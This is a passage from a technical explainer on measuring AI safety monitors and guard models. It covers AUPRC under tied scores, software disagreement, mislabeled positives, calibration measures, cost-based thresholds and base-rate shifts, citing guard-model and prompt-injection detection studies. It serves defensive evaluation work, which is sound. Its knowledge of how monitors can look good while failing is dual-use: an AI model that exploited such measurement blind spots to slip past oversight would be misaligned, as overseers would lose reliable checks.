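The 0.40 is the most defensible figure, because an operator who flags cases with the top score has to flag all ten and gets a precision of 40%. Breaking ties by file order is the worst choice, because many people store positives and negatives in separate files and then join them, which could make a mediocre judge look perfect.

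Ties matter in large datasets too. Yuan (2013), in *Area Under the ROC Curve and the Average Precision*, presents results from a breast-cancer screening trial in which the scans had malignancy scores from 1 to 7. Of 42,570 digital scans, 334 were from patients with cancer. Average precision is 0.14, while joining the points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.21. Much of the difference comes from the 1,061 scans tied at a score of 4, which lower precision from 0.49 to 0.12 in a single step.

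### Scores from the first token

Guard models avoid most ties by using a probability they already calculate. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Llama Guard's first token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and Inan and colleagues use the probability of "unsafe" as the score.

Chu and colleagues give the calculation for their Taiwanese version. If the first token has probability p, the score is p when that token is "unsafe" and 1 − p when it is "safe". A response that begins with "safe" at a probability of 0.97 therefore scores 0.03.

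This is a slight simplification, since some of the remaining 0.03 may belong to tokens other than "unsafe". Dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of the two words would correct for this. Rounding is a bigger risk because a confident model gives many cases probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and saving those to two decimal places would create ties again.

The method requires token probabilities, which some services don't provide. Inan and colleagues left GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure content-safety service out of their AUPRC comparison because neither supplied a probability. They could have included Azure, which returns a severity from 0 to 6, because average precision can be calculated from seven levels, as with the cancer scans. But comparing Azure with a finely graded score would partly measure how coarse its scale was. When a judge gives only yes or no, asking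 it several times, as the mental-health team did, provides a few more levels but costs more.

### Software that disagrees

In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested ten software packages used, by their estimate, in more than 3,000 published studies. On one classifier, the ten packages gave six different areas, from 0.416 to 0.684. The classifier predicted whether blood cells belonged to a certain type. Its output was effectively yes or no, so the area depended almost entirely on how each package handled tied scores. Areas were generally lowest when computed as average precision and highest when the points on the curve were joined by straight lines. Most of the packages gave exactly the same ROC area.

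The choice of package also changed which classifier won. Chen and colleagues used 14 combinations of package and settings to recalculate the results of a contest to predict a pregnancy complication. One of the 13 teams came first under three combinations, tenth under four and last under seven. In another contest with 29 entries, one entry ranked second with one package and 25th with another.

One package, PerfMeas, orders tied cases as they appear in the input file, and Chen and colleagues had listed the positives first. This makes some of the disagreements more extreme than they would be with a shuffled file, but a user might not know to shuffle it.

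The disagreement should be much smaller for finely graded scores. In an earlier comparison in *Precrec*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2016) found only small differences between straight and correctly curved lines on randomly generated data, but warned that ties or severe imbalance can leave neighboring points far apart. Chu and colleagues joined points with straight lines in scikit-learn, a method Chen and colleagues advise against. This probably had little effect on Chu and colleagues' result of 0.970, because they used first-token scores and had 133 positives.

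Chen and colleagues recommend naming the package, its version and its method for joining points, and reporting results from two methods if possible. It is also sensible to shuffle the input and check that the area stays the same.

### Wrong labels

Errors in the labels can distort the estimate more than any of these problems, and a larger dataset doesn't reduce them. Suppose a million cases include 1,000 actual positives, and the labelers mistakenly mark 0.1% of the negatives as positive. The dataset then records 1,999 positives, about half of which are harmless, even though 99.9% of all the labels are correct.

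A perfect monitor ranks the 1,000 true positives first, with a precision of 1 at each. The 999 mislabeled cases are scattered among the other harmless ones, where precision averages below 1%. The mean precision over all 1,999 is about 0.50. The binomial interval around this mean is only 0.48 to 0.53, so the wrong estimate looks reliable. The ROC area also falls, to about 0.75.

The highest score a perfect monitor can get is roughly the share of recorded positives that are real:

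| Negatives labeled positive | Recorded positives that are wrong | AUPRC of a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 91% | 0.11 |

Labeling true positives as negative lowers the measured area much less than labeling negatives as positive at the same rate. If the labelers missed 10% of the true positives and made no other errors, a perfect monitor would still score about 0.90.

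A worse monitor can also score higher than the perfect one. If a team trained its monitor on verdicts from the same model judge that supplied the labels, the monitor might learn to repeat the judge's mistakes. If it ranked all 1,999 recorded positives first, it would score 1.00, even though half of those cases would be harmless.

People disagree often enough to make mislabeled positives a realistic concern. The two people who checked 1,050 pairs for Mishra and colleagues gave different labels to 78 of them and agreed that 93 were harmful. If the second person was always right, 68 (42%) of the 161 pairs the first marked as harmful were mislabeled. Harmful pairs were about four times as common in that sample as in the test set, and false labels usually make up a larger share of the positives when real positives are rarer.

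The remedy that takes the least work is to recheck every recorded positive, whatever score the monitor gave it. In the example, the team would read 1,999 cases instead of a million, and removing the 999 mistakes would restore the perfect monitor's score to 1. Rechecking only the positives that the monitor ranked low would remove mistakes that lower its score but leave in place any mistakes it shares with the labelers.

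## Reading the area alongside calibration measures

AUPRC measures how well a monitor ranks risky cases above harmless ones. Calibration is how closely the monitor's probabilities match how often harm occurs. A monitor can do well on one and badly on the other, so a team that will act on the probabilities needs to measure both. But the usual calibration measures make almost any monitor look well calibrated when positives are rare.

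### Good ranking without calibration, and the reverse

Since AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay high when the probabilities are badly distorted. Suppose a team took the cube root of every probability from a calibrated monitor, which keeps the order the same. A case with a 0.001 probability of being harmful would get 0.1, and a case with a 0.125 probability would get 0.5. Anyone who added up these probabilities to predict the number of harmful cases would greatly overestimate it.

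The opposite example is a constant monitor, which gives every case a probability equal to the base rate. If one case in a thousand is positive, that probability is 0.001. The monitor is perfectly calibrated, because 0.1% of the cases are positive. But its scores don't separate positives from negatives, so its AUPRC is also 0.001, the same as for random scores.

### The standard measures

A reliability diagram sorts cases into bins by predicted probability, then plots each bin's average probability on the horizontal axis and its share of positives on the vertical. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the probabilities are too high.

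Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps between the points and the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |oₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k, N is the total number of cases, oₖ is the share of the bin's cases that are positive, and pₖ is their average probability.

Most papers on guard models use a different version, which bins cases by confidence, the probability that the monitor assigns to its own verdict. A case with a risk probability of 0.1 therefore counts as "safe" with a confidence of 0.9. This version compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts.

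Calibration error binned by confidence in the verdict can hide large errors when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor gives a risk probability of 0.9 to 1,000 cases, of which only 100 are harmful, and 0.1 to 8,000 cases, all harmless. Its confidence in its verdict is 0.9 for both groups, so they share a bin. Of the 9,000 verdicts, 8,100 (90%) are correct, so the bin's calibration error is zero. Binning by risk probability puts the two groups in separate bins, with errors of 0.8 and 0.1.

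The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

If a case's true chance of being positive is q and the monitor reports p, the expected score is q(1−q) + (p−q)². This is lowest when p equals q, so a monitor can't improve its expected score by exaggerating.

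Log loss also rewards accurate probabilities, but it punishes confident mistakes much more heavily:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1−yᵢ) ln(1−pᵢ)]

A positive to which the monitor assigns a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the summed log loss, compared with about 1 for the Brier score. A probability of exactly zero would make the log loss infinite.

Both scores also depend on how well the monitor separates positives from negatives. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of police crash reports, credits Murphy (1973) with dividing the Brier score into three parts. If all the cases in group k have the same probability pₖ, and b is the base rate, then

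Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)² + b(1−b)

The first part measures calibration error. The second measures how far the share of positives in each group differs from the base rate, and a useful monitor produces such differences. The third depends only on the dataset. For the constant monitor, the first two parts are zero, so its Brier score equals the third part, b(1−b).

### Why rare harms make calibration look good

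At a base rate of 0.1%, the constant monitor has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.000999. Both scores look excellent, even though the monitor uses no information about individual cases.

An overconfident monitor can look almost as good. The earlier monitor catches 90% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives. In 100,000 cases, it flags 1,089, of which 90 are positive. Suppose it gives each flagged case a probability of 0.9 and every other case 0.0001. The last row of the table shows the same monitor after a team replaces these values with the actual shares of positives among flagged and unflagged cases, 0.083 and 0.0001.

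| Monitor | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.001 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.008 |
| Overconfident | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.0082 | 0.024 |
| Overconfident, then recalibrated | 0.07 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |

The overconfident monitor's probabilities imply 980 positives among the cases it flags, about 11 times the actual number. Yet its calibration error is under one percentage point, because 99% of the cases have probabilities near zero and add almost nothing to the average. Even a monitor that gave every case a probability of zero would have a calibration error of only 0.1 percentage points.

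The Brier score is hard to interpret for the same reason. The constant and recalibrated monitors' scores differ by less than 0.0001, although the recalibrated monitor catches 90% of the positives and the constant one can't distinguish any of them from the negatives.

### Measures that work better for rare harms

The most useful check is to measure calibration only among the high-scored cases. A team adds up the probabilities of the cases above its threshold and compares the total with the number of positives among them. For the overconfident monitor, the probabilities add up to 980, but only 90 of the cases are positive. The check needs a fair number of positives. With 90, random error is about 20% either way, but with nine, the true figure could be roughly half or twice the observed one.

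A second remedy is to compare the Brier score with the constant monitor's:

relative Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (b(1−b))

The constant monitor gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The overconfident monitor gets −7.2, so its probabilities are far worse than the base rate alone. After recalibration it gets 0.07. Even a good monitor can score this low when harm is this rare, because it can rarely be sure that a particular case is harmful.

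When positives are rare, bins of equal width put nearly all cases into the lowest bin, where errors can cancel out. Suppose a monitor gives a probability of 0.002 to 50,000 harmless cases and zero to another 50,000 cases that include all 100 positives. With ten bins of equal width, every case falls into the first bin, where the average probability and the share of positives are both 0.001. The calibration error is therefore zero, even though the ranking is backwards. Ten bins with 10,000 cases each would give an error of 0.002, which is twice the base rate.

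Even with ten equal-count bins, the top bin would hold 100 times as many cases as there are positives, and the overconfident monitor's calibration error is still 0.009. A team would need much finer bins near the top, and the check on high-scored cases is simpler.

### From probabilities to decisions

Calibration matters because it lets a team derive a threshold from the costs of mistakes. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a missed harm costs 99. If a case has probability p of being positive, flagging it has an expected cost of 1−p, and letting it through has an expected cost of 99p. Flagging is cheaper when

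1 − p < 99p, or p > 0.01

The threshold for flagging a case is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. This rule minimizes expected cost if the monitor's probabilities are right, but it can be costly if they are wrong. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, so the threshold is 1%. If the monitor gives a probability of 0.5% to 1,000 cases that each have a 5% chance of being harmful, the rule lets them all through, at an expected cost of 50 × 99 = 4,950. Flagging them all would have an expected cost of 950.

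Miscalibration affects decisions only if it moves cases across the threshold. The overconfident monitor assigns its flagged cases a probability of 0.9 when the true rate is 0.083, but both are above the threshold of 0.01, so the decisions are the same. If a missed harm carried a loss of only 9, the threshold would be 0.1, which lies between the two probabilities, and the error would matter. The monitor would flag all 1,089 cases, for a loss of 999 from false alarms, when letting them through would have meant a loss of 810.

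A threshold of 0.5 is a poor default for rare harms. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, half of them harmful. Each model effectively flagged an item when it considered harm more likely than not. If the base rate is 0.1% and a missed harm counts 99 times as much as a false flag, the error rates of the five models in the main ranking imply average losses of 0.15 to 0.85 per case. The constant monitor would flag nothing under these conditions, and its average loss would be 0.099, lower than that of all five models. The models would probably do better in practice, because benchmark items are harder than ordinary traffic, but the constant monitor is still a strong competitor.

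A team can also choose a threshold from labeled data without trusting the probabilities. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compares three ways of limiting the share of positives among the cases a system lets through. The comparison uses six datasets covering moderation, agent safety and document search, with limits from 5% to 50%.

- **Trust the probabilities.** The threshold equals the limit. If the probabilities are right, every case let through has a risk below the limit, so the overall share is below it too. This method exceeded the limit in 42% of tests, by an average of 7.1 percentage points over all tests.
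- **Use the observed share.** The threshold is one at which the share of positives let through stayed within the limit on labeled data. This exceeded the limit in 52% of tests, but by an average of only 1.2 points.
- **Require statistical evidence.** A method called Learn Then Test accepts a threshold only if so few missed positives would be unlikely when the true share was above the limit. This exceeded the limit in 8% of tests, by an average of 0.1 points.

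The third method is the safest, but it returned no threshold in 129 of 282 settings. It would also need a lot of labeled data for rare harms. When only 0.1% of cases are harmful, letting everything through would satisfy a 5% limit, so the limit would have to be much lower. Showing that at most one in 10,000 of the cases let through is harmful, at the study's 10% error level, would take at least 23,025 labeled cases below the threshold, none of them harmful.

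### What to do with each combination

The examples in the table come from Messoudi and Mansar's tests, in which about half the cases were positive. Kev is a small open-weight decision model, and Span-01 is a commercial one. The figures are ROC areas because Messoudi and Mansar calculated average precision only for the negative class.

| Ranking | Calibration | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
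| Good | Good | Fine-tuned Kev on prompt injection: ROC area 0.995, ECE 0.024 | Set the threshold from the costs, and recheck both measures after any change to the model or traffic |
| Good | Poor | Qwen3Guard on prompt injection: ROC area 0.968, ECE 0.474 | Keep the monitor, and either recalibrate it or choose a threshold from labeled data |
| Poor | Good | Kev before fine-tuning, on document relevance: ROC area 0.599, ECE 0.051 | Use the probabilities to estimate totals, not to pick out cases, and look for better training data or inputs |
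| Poor | Poor | Span-01 on prompt injection: ROC area 0.288, ECE 0.441 | Check that the scores aren't reversed, then retrain or replace the monitor |

Qwen3Guard's result shows how badly a monitor that ranks well can perform when it is poorly calibrated. When Messoudi and Mansar trusted its probabilities and set a threshold of 15%, attacks made up 47.8% of the inputs it let through, only slightly less than their share of the dataset. When they used the same scores with a threshold from Learn Then Test, that figure fell to 13.5%, and the monitor still let through 93% of the harmless inputs.

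Recalibration can't fix a monitor's poor ranking. If the scores contain no information, the only calibrated output is the base rate for every case. Span-01 is an exception, because it ranks attacks below harmless prompts so often that reversing its scores would give a ROC area of 0.712.

The most common way to recalibrate is temperature scaling. It divides the log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), by a number T that the team fits on labeled data. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5 and keeps their order. Hu found that six general-purpose language models were all overconfident, with best values of T from 2.7 to 9.0. Applying these values cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any verdict.

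Temperature scaling alone is poorly suited to rare harms. With T = 3, it lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.82, which may be sensible, but raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.09. A monitor for rare harms usually also needs a constant added to the log odds. The same adjustment can correct probabilities for a new base rate.

### How well guard models are calibrated

Guard models tend to be overconfident. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets, using the confidence version of calibration error with 15 equal-width bins. The lowest average error was 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging responses (MD-Judge). On one test set, several models, including WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

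They also tried three fixes that need no retraining. Temperature scaling, which rescales the log odds, reduced the average error for responses in eight of nine models. The other two add a constant to the log odds. All three keep the examples in the same order, so they can't change AUPRC. One of the two that add a constant, contextual calibration, measures the guard's preference for "safe" or "unsafe" on a blank input and removes it as bias. This reduced the average error for prompts in five of six models.

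The exception was WildGuard, whose average error rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, which is the correct answer, but the correction treats it as bias and multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. None of the three fixes brought any model's average error below 10%.

The results for LLaDA-Guard are better. Lek and colleagues also use the confidence version and report an average calibration error of 0.088 over seven datasets, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 0.109 for WildGuard. The lead over Llama Guard 3, which averages 0.095, is small. LLaDA-Guard also has the lowest average Brier score and log loss of the 13 models.

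AUPRC and calibration error can rank monitors differently. Qwen3Guard 8B has the highest average AUPRC of all the models but worse calibration than WildGuard. The contrast is sharper on ToxicChat, where ShieldGemma 27B has an AUPRC of only 0.637 and a calibration error of 0.042, while Qwen3Guard 8B has an AUPRC of 0.898 and a calibration error of 0.120. A team choosing between these two by calibration error would pick ShieldGemma 27B, which is much worse at finding toxic prompts.

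LLaDA-Guard's good calibration may not carry over to ordinary traffic. LLaDA-Guard takes the ratio of how well a text fits the label "unsafe" to how well it fits "safe", and turns it into a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. This assumption suits benchmarks with many harmful cases. But if only 0.1% of cases were harmful, a case with a score of 0.9 would have about a 0.9% probability of being harmful, even if the ratio were exactly right.

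None of the datasets that Liu and colleagues used has rare positives either. The lowest share is 12.7%, and two of the datasets contain only harmful prompts. Hu's results suggest that the usual calibration measure could become more misleading when harmful items are rarer. OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest calibration error in Hu's main ranking, missed 54% of the harmful items. Its error, again in the confidence version, was 0.127 overall, 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. If one item in a thousand were harmful, the overall error would fall by about half, to at most about 0.063, but the model would still miss more than half of the harmful items.

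Recall at a fixed threshold can't replace either the area under the curve or a calibration measure. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that adding retrieval to a moderation model called Laya raised the share of posts it classified as offensive from 34.3% to 74.3% on one dataset. A shift like that can raise recall simply because the model flags more of everything, and Laya's ROC area, Brier score and calibration all got worse.

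Some guards produce scores too extreme to be useful for ranking or calibration. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, which left almost no thresholds to choose from. When Na limited the false positive rate to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard, which gives a score without written reasoning, had a calibration error of 4.3% in the confidence version, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.5%.

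Better calibration may also help a threshold carry over to new kinds of input. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that decides a case only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to a human or a stronger model. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, the guard decided 73% to 78% of cases itself when trained with a method that improves calibration, and a much smaller share without that method. The smaller share probably consisted of easier cases, since the guard's F1 score on them was high.

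### When ranking fails but confidence stays high

A monitor can lose its ability to rank while its confidence barely changes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then perturbed the embeddings to imitate an update to the language model, without changing the classifiers.

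The ROC area fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. Average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifiers made 72% of their errors with confidence above 80%. A team that watched only average confidence might have missed the failure, because it is obvious only with labeled cases.

Sahoo and colleagues use the confidence version of calibration error, with five bins between 0.5 and 1. They report a rise from 1.2% to 22.6% in the text but from 6.1% to 26.9% in a chart, and calibration became much worse by either set of figures. Recalibrating would have achieved little, because the classifiers had a ROC area of 50% and so almost no information left to calibrate.

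The disturbance Sahoo and colleagues applied to the embeddings may have been much larger than the turn of about 1 degree they describe. That figure is correct for a shift of 0.02 in a single direction, given embeddings of length 1. But they also used random noise of that size in each of 896 dimensions, which adds up to a length of about 0.6 and turns the embeddings by roughly 31 degrees. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation.

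The reported collapse under a shift in a single direction is also hard to explain. Moving every embedding by the same small amount adds nearly the same constant to each case's log odds, so the ranking should hardly change. A shift like that in a real update could push thousands of harmless cases over the threshold while AUPRC stayed the same. A team should therefore check calibration as well as ranking on a fresh labeled sample after each update.

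## How a change in base rate between splits misleads

Precision depends on the base rate, so a monitor can have very different AUPRCs on two splits even if it separates positives from negatives equally well on both. AI safety teams often use splits whose base rates differ by a factor of ten or more from each other and from live traffic. Comparing AUPRCs across these splits can suggest progress or decline that never happened and lead a team to choose the wrong monitor. The ROC area avoids this problem, but only if the kinds of harmful and harmless cases are the same across splits.

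### Why safety splits differ in base rate

A random sample of traffic contains too few positives to test well for a rare harm. Most teams therefore search for positives, for example by labeling what an older monitor flags, or write their own, often with the help of a language model. Both methods raise the test set's base rate by an amount that depends on the team's effort rather than on how common the harm is in live traffic.

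Discarding negatives has the same effect. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) accepts the practice for training data but warns that it makes precision too optimistic when applied to a test set. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in computer security, where positives can be as rare as one in 10,000. It points out that two teams can draw files from the same malware-scanning service and still get precision-recall curves that aren't comparable, because their subsets have different base rates. It also notes that a single true base rate may not exist. A disease is more common in some places than in others, and a self-harm monitor would presumably have more positives in a mental-health app than in a coding assistant.

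The base rate of the training split matters less than those of the validation and test splits, where teams calculate the AUPRC. Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, explains that changing the training base rate should, in theory, shift all of a classifier's log odds by the same amount. The probabilities change but the order of the cases doesn't, so neither area changes. In practice, adding positives to the training data often improves the ranking because the monitor has more examples to learn from.

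### OpenAI's moderation data

OpenAI's 2022 work on moderation shows how far a search for positives can raise the base rate. Markov and colleagues used active learning to choose which cases to label. The latest version of their monitor scored a large random sample of production traffic, and they picked some cases at random, some that scored above a threshold, and some that scored near 0.5, where the monitor was least certain. In an experiment, they compared this approach with random picking alone, choosing about 2,000 cases in each of three rounds.

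The first two columns of figures show the share of the chosen cases in each category. The other two show AUPRCs from different parts of the same paper.

| Category | Random picks | Active learning | AUPRC, public test set | AUPRC, production validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 0.970 | 0.943 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 0.619 | 0.453 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 0.737 | 0.640 |
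| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 0.797 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 0.807 | 0.621 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.727 | 0.851 |

Active learning raised the share of self-harm cases about twentyfold. The 0.09% share among random picks is rough, since it probably comes from only about five cases in 6,000, and the paper gives 0.04% elsewhere.

These percentages describe cases chosen for labeling, mostly for training, and are not the test sets' base rates. Markov and colleagues could not share their production test set for privacy and legal reasons, so they published results for a set made from public data. OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022) identifies this set as the released file named for its 1,680 samples. At the rate found by random sampling, a set of that size would contain one or two self-harm cases, far too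 few for a useful AUPRC. The set's self-harm base rate is almost certainly much higher, but the paper doesn't state it.

The paper also doesn't give base rates for the production validation set, which had about 5,500 cases. If those cases were sampled at random from live traffic, about five would involve self-harm, and the AUPRC of 0.621 would be extremely noisy. If the set was enriched with self-harm cases, the AUPRC is a poor guide to performance on live traffic unless the degree of enrichment is known.

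A modest difference in base rate could explain why the table shows a lower AUPRC for self-harm in production than in public text. For a monitor whose precision is constant across recall levels, a fall in base rate from 5% to 2% would lower an AUPRC of 0.807 to about 0.62. The two columns may also come from different versions of the monitor. Self-harm may also be harder to detect in production, because the texts there were longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate.

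Comparing categories within one column has the same weakness. Sexual content was about 17 times as common as self-harm among the random picks and 14 times as common among those from active learning. If the test set had similar proportions, sexual content would have a much higher baseline AUPRC than self-harm. But the rarest category in the table has one of the highest AUPRCs in production, so base rates don't explain all the differences between categories.

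Comparing monitors on the same cases is much safer. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives results for a later monitor and links to the same public file. On that file, the AUPRC rose from 0.619 to 0.832 for harassment and from 0.807 to 0.841 for self-harm, but fell from 0.970 to 0.950 for sexual content. A difference in base rate can't have caused these changes if the file and its labels stayed the same. The newer document doesn't state any base rates either, so a developer can't work out what an AUPRC of 0.841 would become on a different service.

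### Two ways to add harmless cases

The base rate of a test set can fall in more than one way, and the two areas respond differently. The earlier ten-case ranking, with positives at ranks 1, 3 and 6, is small enough to show this by hand.

One way is to copy every negative until there are ten of each, with each copy keeping the score of the original. The top positive still has no negatives above it, but the second now has ten above it instead of one, and the third has thirty instead of three. Average precision becomes

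(1 + 2/12 + 3/33) / 3 = 0.419

The ROC area doesn't change, because each positive still outranks the same share of the negatives.

The other way is to add 63 obviously harmless cases, such as requests for the time, that score below every existing case. The precision at each positive stays the same, so average precision does too. The ROC area rises because the same four misordered pairs are now out of 210 instead of 21.

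| Dataset | Positives | Negatives | Base rate | Average precision | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 3 | 7 | 30% | 0.722 | 0.810 |
| Ten copies of every negative | 3 | 70 | 4.1% | 0.419 | 0.810 |
| 63 harmless cases at the bottom | 3 | 70 | 4.1% | 0.722 | 0.981 |

The last two datasets have the same base rate, so you can't predict either area from the base rate alone. The areas depend on where the extra negatives fall in the ranking.

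Average precision is more useful than ROC area for describing both changes to a reviewer. After the copying, the reviewer has to read 33 cases instead of six to find all three positives. After the harmless cases are added at the bottom, the reviewer still has to read six, even though ROC area rises sharply. Someone asking whether the monitor itself has improved would get the right answer from ROC area after the copying and from average precision after the harmless cases are added.

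### Simulations and antibody data

Researchers have disagreed about whether the ROC area is reliable on imbalanced data, partly because they lowered the base rate in different ways. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested both ways in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*.

They began by simulating classifier scores. They drew scores for negatives from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for positives from the same distribution with its mean raised to 0.5, 1 or 1.5, to represent a poor, a middling and a good classifier. The corresponding ROC areas are about 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86. Each dataset had 10,000 cases and a base rate of 1%, 10% or 50%, and they repeated every combination 1,000 times.

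Each classifier's median ROC area was the same at all three base rates, but AUPRC changed drastically. The partial ROC area over false positive rates up to 10% also stayed constant.

This result was certain in advance because the simulations kept the distribution of scores within each class fixed. It still corrects the common belief that a low base rate inflates the ROC area, but it doesn't show whether those distributions stay fixed in real data.

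The second part of the study used real antibody data and a program called Paragraph, which predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Just over a quarter of the cases in the test set were positive. Richardson and colleagues first added or removed negatives at random, which left the ROC area and the partial ROC area unchanged on average but changed AUPRC a great deal. They then lowered the base rate by adding many copies of the lowest-scoring negative. The ROC area rose towards 1 and AUPRC did not change, as in the ten-case ranking.

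They argue that the second procedure makes the problem easier and that the ROC area correctly reflects this. They use this argument to explain why ecologists had reported inflated ROC areas for models of where species live. Extending the map adds distant places where a species obviously can't survive, and rejecting them raises the model's ROC area. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a safety team much, because ordinary traffic is full of inputs that are similarly easy to reject. A team can keep raising the ROC area by padding a test set with greetings and recipe requests, without improving the monitor.

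Adding cases at random probably describes some real changes in base rate fairly well. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a researcher with 100 patients who recruits more and more healthy volunteers. The volunteers should resemble one another however many there are. But *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared metrics on real datasets with different base rates and found that the ROC area varied from 0.70 to 0.79, a narrower range than any other metric tested.

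### Why subtracting or dividing by the base rate fails

Adjusting the AUPRC for the base rate may not make it comparable across datasets. Richardson and colleagues tried three adjustments, and none removed the effect of the base rate. They subtracted the base rate, which is about the AUPRC of a random ranking, divided by it, and used a rescaling that takes account of the random score.

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 100 scored positives and 100 scored negatives, then repeats each negative 99 times to lower the base rate from 50% to 1%. Average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354, while the ROC area stayed at 0.866. Subtracting the base rate from average precision gives 0.384 at the 50% base rate and 0.344 at 1%, which are fairly close. Dividing by the base rate gives 1.8 and 35, which would suggest that the same scores had become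 20 times as good.

Subtraction came close in that example only because of the shape of the curve. The two classifiers that Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated, both with a ROC area of 0.8, behave quite differently. The crowded-top classifier mixes negatives with the positives at the top of the list, and the clean-top classifier puts almost only positives there. Richardson and colleagues used the same two distributions in their simulations. The table gives each classifier's AUPRC, computed from the integral, along with the two adjustments.

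| Classifier | Base rate | AUPRC | Minus base rate | Divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded top | 50% | 0.74 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Crowded top | 10% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Crowded top | 1% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Clean top | 50% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| Clean top | 10% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 5.3 |
| Clean top | 1% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 26 |

The clean-top classifier seems to do best at a base rate of 10% and worst at 1% after subtraction, but best at 1% after division. It separates the classes equally well in all three rows. As the base rate falls, the crowded-top classifier's score drops by a factor of more than ten after subtraction but doubles after division.

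No single adjustment for the base rate can work for both classifiers, because its effect depends on where each one makes its mistakes. Precision is 1 at any base rate on the part of the curve where positives rank above all negatives. On the rest of the curve, precision falls roughly in proportion to the base rate once positives are rare. AUPRC averages precision over both parts, and their relative sizes differ between classifiers.

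McDermott and colleagues note that some people prefer AUPRC because it depends on the base rate, but they reject this as a reason to use it for comparing models in general. Baygin and colleagues note that the F1 score, the Brier score, log loss and expected calibration error also change when only the mix of classes changes.

### When the better monitor depends on the base rate

If a team compares monitors on the same split and its base rate is too high, all the AUPRCs will be too high. The best monitor will often still come first, but not always.

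Suppose monitor A scores half of the positives above every negative and scatters the rest evenly among the negatives. This might happen if there are two styles of attack and it detects one perfectly and the other no better than chance. Monitor B scores every positive above 90% of the negatives but mixes the positives evenly with the remaining 10%.

For monitor A, the false positive rate F is 0 until recall R reaches one half, and then rises evenly to 1, so F = 2R − 1. Its average over the positives is 0.25, for a ROC area of 0.75. The first half of the precision-recall curve has a precision of 1 and contributes 0.5 to the area. With b for the base rate, the whole area is

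AUPRC of A = 1/2 + ∫ b×R / (b×R + (1−b)×(2R−1)) dR, from R = 1/2 to 1

= 1/2 + b / (2×(2−b)) + b×(1−b) / (2−b)² × ln(2/b)

For monitor B, F is always one tenth of R. Its average over the positives is 0.05, for a ROC area of 0.95. Recall cancels out of the formula for precision, so the curve is a flat line:

AUPRC of B = b / (b + (1−b)/10) = 10b / (1 + 9b)

| Base rate | AUPRC of A | AUPRC of B |
|---|---|---|
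| 50% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 15% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Monitor B has a higher AUPRC than monitor A on a balanced split, but a lower one whenever the base rate is below about 15%. At a base rate of 1%, A's AUPRC is more than five times B's. The two ROC areas stay at 0.75 and 0.95 at every base rate.

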